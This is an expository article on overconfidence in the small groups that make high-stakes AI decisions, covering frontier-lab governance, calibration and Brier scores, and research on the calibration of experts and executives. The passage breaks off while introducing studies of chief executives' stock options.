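# Overconfidence and hubris in small groups that make high-stakes AI decisions

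## Who decides at AI companies, and how overconfidence is measured

Overconfidence is being more certain than the evidence warrants about a fact, one's own abilities, or how one compares with other people. Psychologists have studied it for more than half a century, at first mostly in students and later in physicians, forecasters, and executives. Hubris and group polarization are also relevant when a few people hold power together. Hubris is overconfidence combined with power, past success, and contempt for advice and criticism. Group polarization is the tendency of groups to come out of a discussion with a more extreme version of their members' average starting view.

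Overconfidence and hubris matter in AI because a few dozen founders, executives and directors decide what happens with the most capable systems, and their mistakes could affect many people outside their companies. Almost none of the research on overconfidence took place inside these companies, so applying it to them is mostly argument by analogy.

### The decisions and the people who make them

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its leaders repeatedly decide whether to start training a new model, which can occupy large data centers for months. They also decide when their own staff may use it, often well before the public can. This matters because staff can use the model to help build its successor. Finally, they decide whether to release it and with what safeguards, and whether to pause any of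 this when something looks wrong. Each decision depends on someone's estimate of a probability, such as the probability that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that a rival will get ahead if the lab waits.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented case because a company must disclose who controls it before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic published the required filing in October 2026. Its shares began trading on November 19, and Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of the sale the next day. It was the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

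Anthropic's board has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists who held them shortly before the company's listing. Holders of common stock had elected two directors, the siblings Dario Amodei (the chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (the president), and investors with preferred stock had elected one, Yasmin Razavi. The other four seats belonged to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have no financial stake in the company, but one of them had been empty since a director resigned in May. The trust's appointees therefore made up only half of the six sitting directors. If they had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could have broken the tie, provided he had no conflict of interest.

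The listing changed who elects the three directors outside the trust's control, while the trust kept its four seats. Anthropic created a single "Class F" share and placed it in a company that its seven co-founders own. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the terms. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of those three directors, but it gives no claim on the company's profits. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9%. If a majority of the co-founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders in it for 90 days.

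Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* says, as an example of the trust's purpose, that it can make sure leaders have a reason to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above every other goal. When former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke became a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of management and investors, with no equity in the company.

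Their power is indirect, though. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, pointed out that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore have influence mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. They may also be overruled. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run the company through their share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have their own share class, which Anthropic planned as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

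These arrangements settle who picks the directors, but not who decides day to day whether a model ships. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he had seen no explicit mandate for leaving such questions to the board. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, thought the filing was clearer about who can pause a release, but that investors should test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose two members in October were the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

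In October 2026, with one seat empty on the board and one on the trust, there were six directors, four trustees and seven co-founders. Two of the co-founders were also directors, so the arrangement involved only fifteen people. The founders also helped select the first trustees, so the fifteen did not all get their positions independently. Frazier called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

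The other large developers differ in form more than in numbers. At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company, although many of the foundation's directors sit on both boards. Stokel-Walker reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and that the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. (OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and had him back four days later, so a power on paper may not be a power in use.)

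Google DeepMind is a division of Google. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Google's management, which answers to the board of the parent company, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold roughly half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta and holds a majority of its shareholder votes. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded and controls, has owned xAI since February 2026.

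### Calibration and the Brier score

To tell whether any of these people are overconfident, we would need to compare the probabilities they state with what then happens. Calibration is the match between the two. If a person is well calibrated, nine in ten of the claims she gives a 90% probability turn out true, as do six in ten of those she gives 60%. Researchers measure calibration by collecting many forecasts, grouping them by stated probability and counting how often the events in each group occurred.

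The most common measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.250 whatever happens, which makes that score a useful minimum standard for competence.

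Suppose a director makes 100 claims, holds each of them at 90%, and is right about 57. Every true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and every false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Her score is

0.57 × 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.81 ≈ 0.354,

a good deal worse than that of a colleague who shrugs and says 50% to everything. Had she said 57% each time, with exactly the same knowledge, her score would have been

0.57 × 0.43² + 0.43 × 0.57² ≈ 0.245.

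The difference, about 0.109, is the square of the 33-point gap between her confidence and her accuracy. In general, if a forecaster says *q* for events that happen with frequency *p*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who wants a good Brier score therefore does best to report what she believes, without hedging or exaggerating.

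A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. The director who says 57% for every claim is perfectly calibrated but barely beats a coin flip. A better-informed colleague might sort the same 100 claims into one group that comes true 95% of the time and another that comes true 5% of the time. If he states those probabilities, he is no better calibrated than she is, but his Brier score is much better, at about 0.048.

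Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent claims at 90% confidence will still get three or more wrong about 7% of the time, so a record of seven out of ten does little to prove overconfidence. Leaders of AI companies make only a handful of comparable decisions a year, and a catastrophe, the outcome that worries people most, would not provide a long series of results to average.

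### Three kinds of overconfidence

The psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy, in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008), argued that researchers had been using one word for three different errors:

- Overestimation is thinking one's own performance, control or chance of success is better than it is. A chief executive who expects her safety team to find nine in ten of a model's serious flaws, when it finds half, is overestimating.
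- Overplacement is wrongly thinking oneself better than others. Her belief that her company is more careful than its rivals would be overplacement if it is in fact no more careful than they are.
- Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. It shows up as ranges that are too narrow or probabilities that are too extreme, such as a forecast that some capability will arrive "between March and June" from someone whose forecasts usually miss by a year.

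These three kinds of overconfidence don't always rise and fall together. Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement moved in opposite directions when people took a series of ten-question trivia quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and estimated their own scores and other people's. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own scores but believed they had done worse than others. On the easy quizzes, they underestimated their own scores but believed they had done better than others.

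Moore and Healy's explanation requires only imperfect information, not ego. Suppose people have learned to expect about 5 out of 10 on a trivia quiz. A person's score depends on how easy the quiz is and how much she knows. When she finishes, she has only a rough impression of how she did, so she sensibly estimates her own score as closer to 5 than that impression suggests. She can infer something from it about how easy the quiz was, but nothing about what other people know, so she estimates their scores as closer still to 5.

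To put numbers on it, assume that quizzes vary in difficulty as much as people vary in knowledge, and that the error in her impression is equally large. In the standard (normal) model, the best estimate of her own score then lies two-thirds of the way from 5 to her impression, and the best estimate of someone else's lies one-third of the way. For a typical test-taker, whose impression happens to be right, this gives:

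| Quiz | Actual score, own and others' | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' scores | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 3 | 4 | Overestimates herself, places herself too low |
| Easy | 8 | 7 | 6 | Underestimates herself, places herself too high |

Moore and Healy found that overprecision was more persistent than overestimation and overplacement, which reversed with the difficulty of the task. They also found that overprecision reduces the other two. In the example, a person who trusts her rough impression too much will not pull her estimates back toward 5 as far as she should, so her estimates end up closer to the actual scores.

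Nobody has shown that this pattern holds at AI companies. If it does, the difficulty of a task should strongly affect leaders' overconfidence. Keeping control of a system more capable than any before it is presumably hard, so leaders would probably overrate their chance of success at it, but not necessarily think themselves better at it than their rivals. A leader's conviction that his lab is the responsible one would fit better with tasks that feel routine. Whether or not the pattern holds, a finding about one kind of overconfidence can't be used as evidence of another.

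### Statistical objections

The test-taker in the table used what she knew as well as anyone could, but a researcher who looked only at the hard quiz would still have recorded her as overestimating herself. Much of the classic evidence for overconfidence is open to this kind of objection.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be paired with less extreme ones, can make a plot of accuracy against stated confidence show overconfidence even when people have no bias. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu pointed out that this can happen when stated confidence contains random error. Some of the claims that a person rates at 95% get that rating only because the error pushed it upward, so claims rated at 95% come true less often than that, and the person looks overconfident. If researchers instead group the same judgments by how likely the events really were,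 people's confidence in the near-certain events is too low on average, and the same people look underconfident.

The choice of questions can also make people look more overconfident than they are. In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people which of two German cities was larger. Overconfidence disappeared when the cities were drawn at random. It appeared in a typical general-knowledge quiz, where the questions were not randomly drawn and many had surprising answers. Judging lab leaders by their failure to predict a few famous surprises in AI may create the same selection problem, since people tend to forget the years when things went roughly as expected.

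*Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), by the economists Jean-Pierre Benoît and Juan Dubra, questions whether the finding that most people rate themselves above average is evidence of overplacement. In the standard example, Ola Svenson's 1981 survey, 88% of the American respondents considered themselves safer than the median driver. This seems to imply that at least 38% of the respondents were wrong, since at most half of a group can be safer than its median.

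When most people in a group believe they are probably in its better half, they are not necessarily being irrational. Suppose half of all drivers are safe, with a 10% chance of an accident in a given year, and half are unsafe, with a 50% chance. At first, nobody knows which half they belong to. After a year, 70% of drivers have had no accident. By Bayes' rule, each of them has a 0.45/0.70 chance of being a safe driver, or about 64%, so 70% of the population can correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half. The 30% who had accidents should put their own chance of being safe at about 17%. Averaged over everyone, these beliefs come to exactly 50%, which matches the true share of safe drivers.

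That last condition limits the argument. If everyone is rational, the probabilities that people assign to being in the top tenth must average 10%, so at most a fifth of them can think it more likely than not that they belong there. If half of a group of founders each thought so, Benoît and Dubra's argument could not account for all of them. For the top half, however, the same arithmetic rules out almost nothing, so the finding that most of a group think they are above average is, alone, almost worthless as evidence of overconfidence.

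Some evidence of overconfidence survives these objections. In 2015, Benoît, Dubra and Moore reported two experiments designed to get around the objection to overplacement. People taking easy quizzes placed themselves higher than any rational population with a good understanding of the quizzes could. On overprecision, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004) accounted for the effect of random error and still found that people's ranges were too narrow. Comparing average confidence with average accuracy over a fair sample of questions also avoids much of the problem with regression, because random errors in both directions largely cancel.

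Of the three kinds of overconfidence, overprecision has the best support. People do overestimate themselves on hard tasks, but some of that is what sensible people do when they know little. Overplacement needs the most careful measurement, and it is also what people most often mean when they casually call founders arrogant.

### Confidence, appetite for risk and sales talk

A leader can take a risk that many people would call reckless without being overconfident. Suppose she believes that a new model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and she trains it anyway. If the evidence supports 10%, she is well calibrated, and teaching her to forecast better would not change her decision. Her fault, if it is one, lies in how she weighs the gains against the harm, or in imposing such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

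Suppose a colleague of hers sees the same evidence, puts the chance at 1%, and votes to stop because he considers even 1% too high. He is the overconfident one, but also the more cautious. A decision to go ahead depends on both what people believe the odds are and what odds they will accept, so the decision alone does not reveal either one.

A single outcome would not help much to tell them apart either. If there is no catastrophe, her forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01 and his forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, where lower is better. Even if 10% was correct, he would get the better score nine times in ten, and each good outcome may make his kind of confidence look like experience.

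Optimism, by contrast, is a tendency to expect good outcomes, and it is an error only if they happen less often than the optimist expects. A pessimist can be as overprecise as an optimist. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 99% when the evidence supports 60% makes the same kind of mistake as someone who puts it at 1% when the evidence supports 40%.

Leaders' public statements also may not reflect their beliefs. A founder talks to investors, recruits, regulators and competitors, and has reasons to sound certain to some of them and worried to others. The filing for Anthropic's listing, for example, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Lichtenberg noted, yet Mowshowitz thought it played the danger down quite a lot to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both can be right, because companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect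 themselves from lawsuits and write the rest of it to sell shares. Neither purpose has much to do with stating a probability they would bet on.

Better evidence would be probabilities that leaders wrote down in advance, about events whose outcomes could be clearly judged later, when the leaders had something to lose if they were wrong. Otherwise, one can at least ask a leader for a probability before asking for the decision. The answer "it will be fine" is too vague to check. A leader who answers "10%, and we should go ahead" has given a forecast, and can then argue for the decision on grounds of values and consent.

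## How well calibrated experts are

People in high-stakes jobs seldom state probabilities that anyone can check. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials between 2015 and 2023 and collected 63,130 such judgments. He found them so overconfident that most would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. Political experts and technical specialists also tend to be overconfident, but a few professions are well calibrated, and one group of intelligence analysts was underconfident.

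### National security officials

The officials Friedman surveyed came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at four military colleges in North America and Europe. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes over 90% of the students took part, so the results don't come only from those most willing to answer surveys.

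Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. Most statements concerned present facts, so Friedman could score those judgments immediately. About 2,500 judgments were forecasts, which he scored later.

When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they answered with complete certainty (0% or 100%), they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared them with online workers who took the same survey as one of the classes, and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament with different questions.

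| Stated probability | How often true: officials | How often true: online workers | How often true: tournament volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

An official who said 95% was therefore only slightly more likely to be right than one who said 80%.

The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 for always answering 50%. About 68% of them scored worse than 0.250, and 16% did worse than they could have expected from picking probabilities at random. They had some knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but overconfidence worsened their scores about as much as that knowledge improved them. Friedman calculated that 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about every judgment.

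He also found that the officials were too ready to believe whatever statement they were shown. He gave half of a group one version of a question, such as the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. A committee that asks only how likely a plan is to work should therefore expect a more optimistic answer than if it asked how likely the plan is to fail.

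These were quick survey answers. An official advising on a real operation would have more time, more information and colleagues to argue with, so Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis and officials often have to decide in a hurry. That is plausible, but his data can't show how much of the error a careful review would correct.

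The choice of questions also matters, because a quiz full of surprising answers makes anyone look overconfident. Friedman used more than 250 questions, and the officials were overconfident on nearly any subset of them. They were also overconfident when they expressed their certainty in words, as statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. The degree of overconfidence probably depends on the questions Friedman chose, but the finding that the officials were overconfident seems reliable.

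### Political experts and technical specialists

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known study of experts' forecasts. According to PanAm Post's *Why experts almost always get it wrong* (2019), he collected roughly 28,000 predictions from 284 experts between 1984 and 2003. Experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*.

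Tetlock's experts did slightly better than random guessing and beat undergraduates, so the common summary that "experts do no better than chance" is a little unfair. But the experts were overconfident, those with more experience did no better than those with less, and simple statistical models beat them all.

Tetlock thinks political experts are good at other things, such as asking insightful questions and imagining possible futures. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he recalled that the best of them gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%. One election can't show which number was right, but the more confident forecasts scored much worse when Clinton lost. The Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.49 for a forecast of 70% and 0.96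 for a forecast of 98%.

Political forecasting may simply be too hard, so it helps to look at specialists answering questions about their own technical fields. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, has spent decades collecting such answers. As Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, explain, each expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value for some unknown quantity. She should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one, which leaves a 90% range between them. To test her, the researchers add questions from her field whose answers they know or soon will. In one study of food poisoning, they asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. (The answer was 200.)

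Cooke's group then calculates the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as this one. If four of ten true values fall outside her 90% ranges, for example, that chance is about 1%. In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) reported that 140 of 530 experts (26%) passed this test at the usual 5% level. If all of them were perfectly calibrated, around 95% should pass. Experts can also fail by making their ranges too wide or by consistently guessing too high, but in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) found that underconfidence was relatively rare.

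Nane and Cooke published enough detail on one panel to count the share of true values that fell inside the experts' 90% ranges, which is different from a pass rate. In that panel, 20 specialists answered 16 questions about ice sheets. Between 54% and 60% of the true values fell inside the ranges, depending on how one counts values right at the edge. The best expert's ranges contained at least 14 of the 16 true values, and the worst expert's contained no more than four.

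One panel can't represent all of Cooke's studies, but the figure is not unusual. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) puts the typical share for people in general at about 50%.

McKenzie and colleagues found a reason why expertise may not reduce overconfidence. They asked information technology professionals and students about the IT industry and the students' university, so each group was expert on one topic. For each question, participants gave a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. Experts' best guesses were closer to the truth, but their ranges were narrower, so the ranges contained the true value about as often as novices' did. In a second experiment, both experts and novices wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident.

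Some experts are better calibrated than others, though. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) shuffled the answers among the members of each of 49 panels a thousand times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 cases, compared with the two or three expected if differences between experts were just luck.

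Agreement among experts doesn't help identify the good ones unless one already knows whether the panel as a whole is accurate. On one of the ice-sheet questions, 15 of the 20 specialists gave ranges that were entirely below the true value. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, examined 40 panels and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be more accurate in panels that were accurate overall, and less accurate in panels that were not.

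### Forecasters who are well calibrated

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. When American forecasters say there is a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Expert bridge players are also very well calibrated when they estimate how likely they are to win the number of tricks they have promised.

A Canadian study tested forecasts about politics, a subject far from weather and card games. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by 15 government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. The forecasts came from real intelligence reports between 2005 and 2011. One gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts included numerical probabilities in internal drafts but left them out of the finished reports.

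The analysts' Brier score was 0.074 (lower is better), and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Someone who always forecast the overall percentage of events that happened would have scored 0.240. The analysts' ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones lowered their score from that baseline by 0.182, and imperfect calibration raised it by only 0.016. Most of that 0.016 came from underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

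Mandel and Barnes left out many forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous or the wording too vague. Counting the ambiguous outcomes raised the score to only 0.090, and treating the vague forecasts as 50% raised it to 0.097. Some of the questions were hard, and the analysts were more underconfident on those. In a follow-up on 2,013 forecasts, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), the same researchers again found underconfidence, and no sign that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy.

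Other intelligence forecasts have been less well calibrated. Friedman cites an analysis of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Another analysis found that 99 American forecasts on a range of subjects were poorly calibrated overall, overconfident in some areas and underconfident in others.

### Does feedback explain the difference?

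The usual explanation for good calibration is quick, clear, repeated feedback. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out within a day whether it rained, can't easily dispute the result, and forecasts again the next day. If it rains on only half of her 70% days, she can notice and adjust. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly reached a similar conclusion, that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had a long time to learn.

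The explanation fits some of the evidence better than the rest:

| Group | Feedback on their probabilities | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Within days, clear, constant | Very good |
| Expert bridge players | Within minutes, clear, constant | Very good |
| Tournament volunteers | Scores as each question closed | Moderately overconfident |
| Friedman's officials | None before the survey | Very overconfident |
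| Tetlock's experts | Slow and open to argument | Overconfident |
| Canadian analysts | Not systematic | Underconfident |
| Traders and investment bankers | Quick results on trades and deals, but rarely on probabilities | Overconfident |

Friedman's officials fit this pattern well. Every class told him that they had never received feedback on their probabilities or realized that anyone could collect it. Lack of practice may not be the whole problem, though, because a two-minute warning about earlier classes' overconfidence improved the officials' scores somewhat. Tetlock's experts also fit. He found that experts tend to take full credit for forecasts that look wise afterward and explain away the others, which is much easier when the outcome is debatable. They may also have had little reason to improve. According to The New Yorker, he found that pundits who gave interesting interviews tended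 to get more press coverage, although being interesting was only weakly related to being right.

The tournament volunteers forecast world politics, as Tetlock's experts did. They were overconfident, but much less so than Friedman's officials, so decent calibration is possible on this subject.

Overconfidence is harder to explain in traders and bankers, because they find out quickly whether they made money. Even so, *True Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2013) reports overconfidence among them that knowledge plus random error can't account for. Perhaps profit is the wrong kind of feedback, since a trader can make or lose money whether their estimated range was far too narrow or just right. Doctors have a similar problem. Mandel and Barnes point out that a doctor whose patient recovers has little reason to question the original forecast, even if the patient would have recovered anyway.

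The Canadian analysts are the clearest exception, since they avoided overconfidence without systematic feedback. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability was the reason. The analysts had to defend each forecast to their managers and often to other experts, and they knew that a mistake on an important question would have serious consequences. That would explain why they were most cautious on the important questions. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody compared them with similar analysts who faced less scrutiny.

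Still, the analysts' underconfidence is what one would expect when forecasts are scrutinized but their accuracy isn't tracked, since people can learn from scrutiny to be careful but not how careful to be. Mandel and Barnes found that replacing the analysts' 75% with 90%, their 90% with 100%, and so on would have cut their typical calibration error from about 13 percentage points to 5. An organization can make such a correction only if it tracks the accuracy of its forecasts, and most intelligence organizations don't, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021).

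Feedback probably explains much of why some experts are better calibrated than others, but feedback about the wrong thing isn't enough, and people can avoid overconfidence without it. These comparisons also can't isolate the effect of feedback, because the groups differed in other ways. Weather forecasters have excellent computer models as well as daily feedback. Friedman's officials had a few minutes per survey, while the Canadian analysts had colleagues and time to revise.

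### When to trust an expert's confidence

Nobody has tested the following questions as a checklist, but the evidence suggests asking them before relying on someone's stated confidence:

1. Has she written down probabilities for many similar questions before anyone knew the answers?
2. Did the answers come soon, and were they too clear to argue about?
3. Has someone compared her probabilities with those answers and shown her the result? Profits, promotions and the absence of a disaster don't count.
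4. Could her own actions have hidden her mistakes, as when a doctor treats a patient who would have recovered anyway?
5. Does she answer to skeptical people who will remember a confident mistake, or to an audience that rewards bold claims?
6. Is the new question really like the ones in her record?

The first three matter most, because a good record is direct evidence of calibration, while accountability is only a reason to hope for it. Even a short record can reveal a large error. Suppose someone makes 20 independent claims, each with 90% confidence. If they are well calibrated, they will get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. If they are as overconfident as Friedman's officials, they will do so more than 90% of the time. Distinguishing 90% accuracy from 80% takes closer to a hundred claims.

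When there is no track record, Friedman advises treating a claim that seems likely as closer to 60% than 90%. That seems a reasonable starting point for quick judgments, but it would have made the Canadian analysts' forecasts worse, because they were already too cautious. Any correction should be based on the forecasters' track record if there is one.

When experts decide whether to release an AI model, they may be able to build a track record on only some of the forecasts involved. The head of a safety team could predict whether the model will pass each of its next fifty evaluations, and within months she would have a useful record of how well calibrated she is. She can't build one for the claim that releasing the model won't cause a catastrophe, and her success with evaluations wouldn't tell us much about whether that claim is right. If she is 99% sure of it, other people should judge it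 by her reasons, since nobody has been able to check her confidence on anything similar.

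## How well calibrated executives are

In the largest test of executives' calibration, *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) collected more than 13,300 stock market forecasts from chief financial officers and other senior finance staff. The respondents gave ranges they considered 80% likely to contain the market's return, but the return fell within those ranges only 36% of the time.

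The evidence on chief executives is less direct, because researchers usually infer their confidence from what they do with their own stock options. It links overconfidence to worse takeovers but also to more innovation.

### Finance chiefs' forecasts of the stock market

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, a Duke University survey asked finance chiefs about the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They filled in three numbers for its return over the next year:

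- a low value, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be below it
- the return they expected
- a high value, with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be above it

The finance chiefs' low and high values were meant to have an 80% chance of containing the return. On average, their range ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 percentage points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of actual one-year returns ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. Only about 3% of the finance chiefs gave a range that wide.

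Ben-David and colleagues also converted each range into an implied volatility, which is the standard deviation of returns that the person seemed to expect:

implied volatility = (high value − low value) / 2.65

For the average range, this is 14.5 / 2.65, or about 5.5%. The index's actual volatility since 1950 was 13.9%. (In an exact normal distribution, an 80% range is 2.56 standard deviations wide. The 2.65 comes from a common approximation, and the choice makes little difference here.)

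The return fell below the range 31% of the time and above it 33% of the time, so optimism does not explain the misses. The finance chiefs also had no special knowledge that would justify narrow ranges, since their forecasts had no detectable relationship with what the market did next.

The number of forecasts makes the result look more precise than it is. The 13,300 forecasts covered only 40 one-year returns, most of which overlapped, so a single crash could make hundreds of people wrong. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and got a standard error of 7.8 percentage points, which still puts the result more than five standard errors below 80%. Even in the calm years from 2003 to 2006, the ranges contained the return only 59% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues also cite a replication by Kotaro Inoue and colleagues, in which Japanese executives' 80% ranges for their own stock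 market contained the return 36% of the time.

Usually only 5% to 8% of the people invited answered the survey, but the researchers found no sign that overprecise finance chiefs were more likely to respond. To check whether respondents were simply bad with numbers, one survey asked them to estimate, without a calculator, how many years it would take $1 to grow to $1 million if it doubled every year. About half the answers were within a year of the correct answer, 20, and people who did badly did not give narrower ranges.

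### Forecasts about their own companies

Predicting the stock market isn't a finance chief's main job, but finance chiefs were probably overconfident about their own companies' investments too. In 2007, Ben-David and colleagues asked 331 of them the same three-part question about the annual return on the investments their company was making that year. The volatility implied by their answers averaged 5.3%. Nobody collected the projects' actual returns, but the volatility of public companies' overall return on invested capital was 36.5%, so the ranges were probably much too narrow.

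Finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects. The relationship was somewhat stronger among those with more influence over their company's investments. Overprecision also lasted, with a correlation of 0.53 between the one-year scores of people who answered twice, at least a year apart.

The links to what companies did are weaker. Companies whose finance chiefs were one standard deviation more overprecise than average about the market's ten-year return invested an extra 0.6% of their assets a year, compared with an average of 8.7%. Companies whose finance chiefs were that much more overprecise about the one-year return had extra debt worth 1.3% of assets, compared with an average of 22.5%. The link with investment was not statistically significant for the one-year forecasts, nor was the link with debt for the ten-year forecasts.

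Investment also rose somewhat more after a company hired a finance chief who was overprecise about the long term. That could mean overprecise people invest more, or that companies planning to expand hire bolder people. Ben-David and colleagues say they can't tell which.

### Finance chiefs learn slowly from misses

Many finance chiefs answered the survey repeatedly, so researchers can check whether experience helped. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and analyzed 14,800 forecasts from people who could be followed over time. It added more than six years of new forecasts, but it used the same survey, so it doesn't independently confirm the earlier result.

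The finance chiefs expected an average return of 5.0%, which matched the actual average, but they greatly underestimated how much a single year's return could differ from it. Their ranges implied a volatility of 5.5%, while the actual figure was 17.1%. If returns are normally distributed around the expected value with that actual volatility, a range of the average width, 14.3 points, should contain the return about 32% of the time. The chiefs' ranges contained it 31.5% of the time, so their narrowness alone is enough to explain the misses. That share fell to 24% in the surveys after mid-2011.

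Among people who forecast again a year later, those whose range had missed the actual return widened it by about 2 points, from an average of 12.3, but they needed to widen it by nearly 30. Those whose range had contained the return narrowed it by more than 5 points.

Some of this may be regression to the mean rather than learning. People who missed had often given unusually narrow ranges, so their next ranges would have been wider anyway. If so, learning accounts for even less than the 2 points.

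The finance chiefs who gave the narrowest ranges most needed to widen them, but they adjusted least after a miss. Those whose first four ranges averaged less than 10 points widened later ones by only 0.3 points after a miss, while those who started above 20 points widened theirs by more than 7. Experience didn't help much either. Finance chiefs widened their ranges by 3 points after missing with their first forecast, but this effect had disappeared by the ninth.

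Boutros and colleagues suggest an explanation based on Bayes' rule. Someone who is nearly certain that the market is calm will treat a crash as a fluke and barely change her mind. Each new year of data also makes her more certain of whatever she now believes. Her overprecision therefore persists, because it limits how much she learns from being wrong.

The stock market's return is public and hard to dispute, yet it did little to improve these executives' calibration. This suggests that good calibration takes more than clear feedback. Finance chiefs get far fewer results than weather forecasters, and they have to remember the range they predicted last year to learn anything from this year's return.

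### Judging chief executives by their stock options

Chief executives rarely provide long series of forecasts, so the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for signs of overconfidence in how executives managed their own money. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (2004) covers 477 large American companies from 1980 to 1994.

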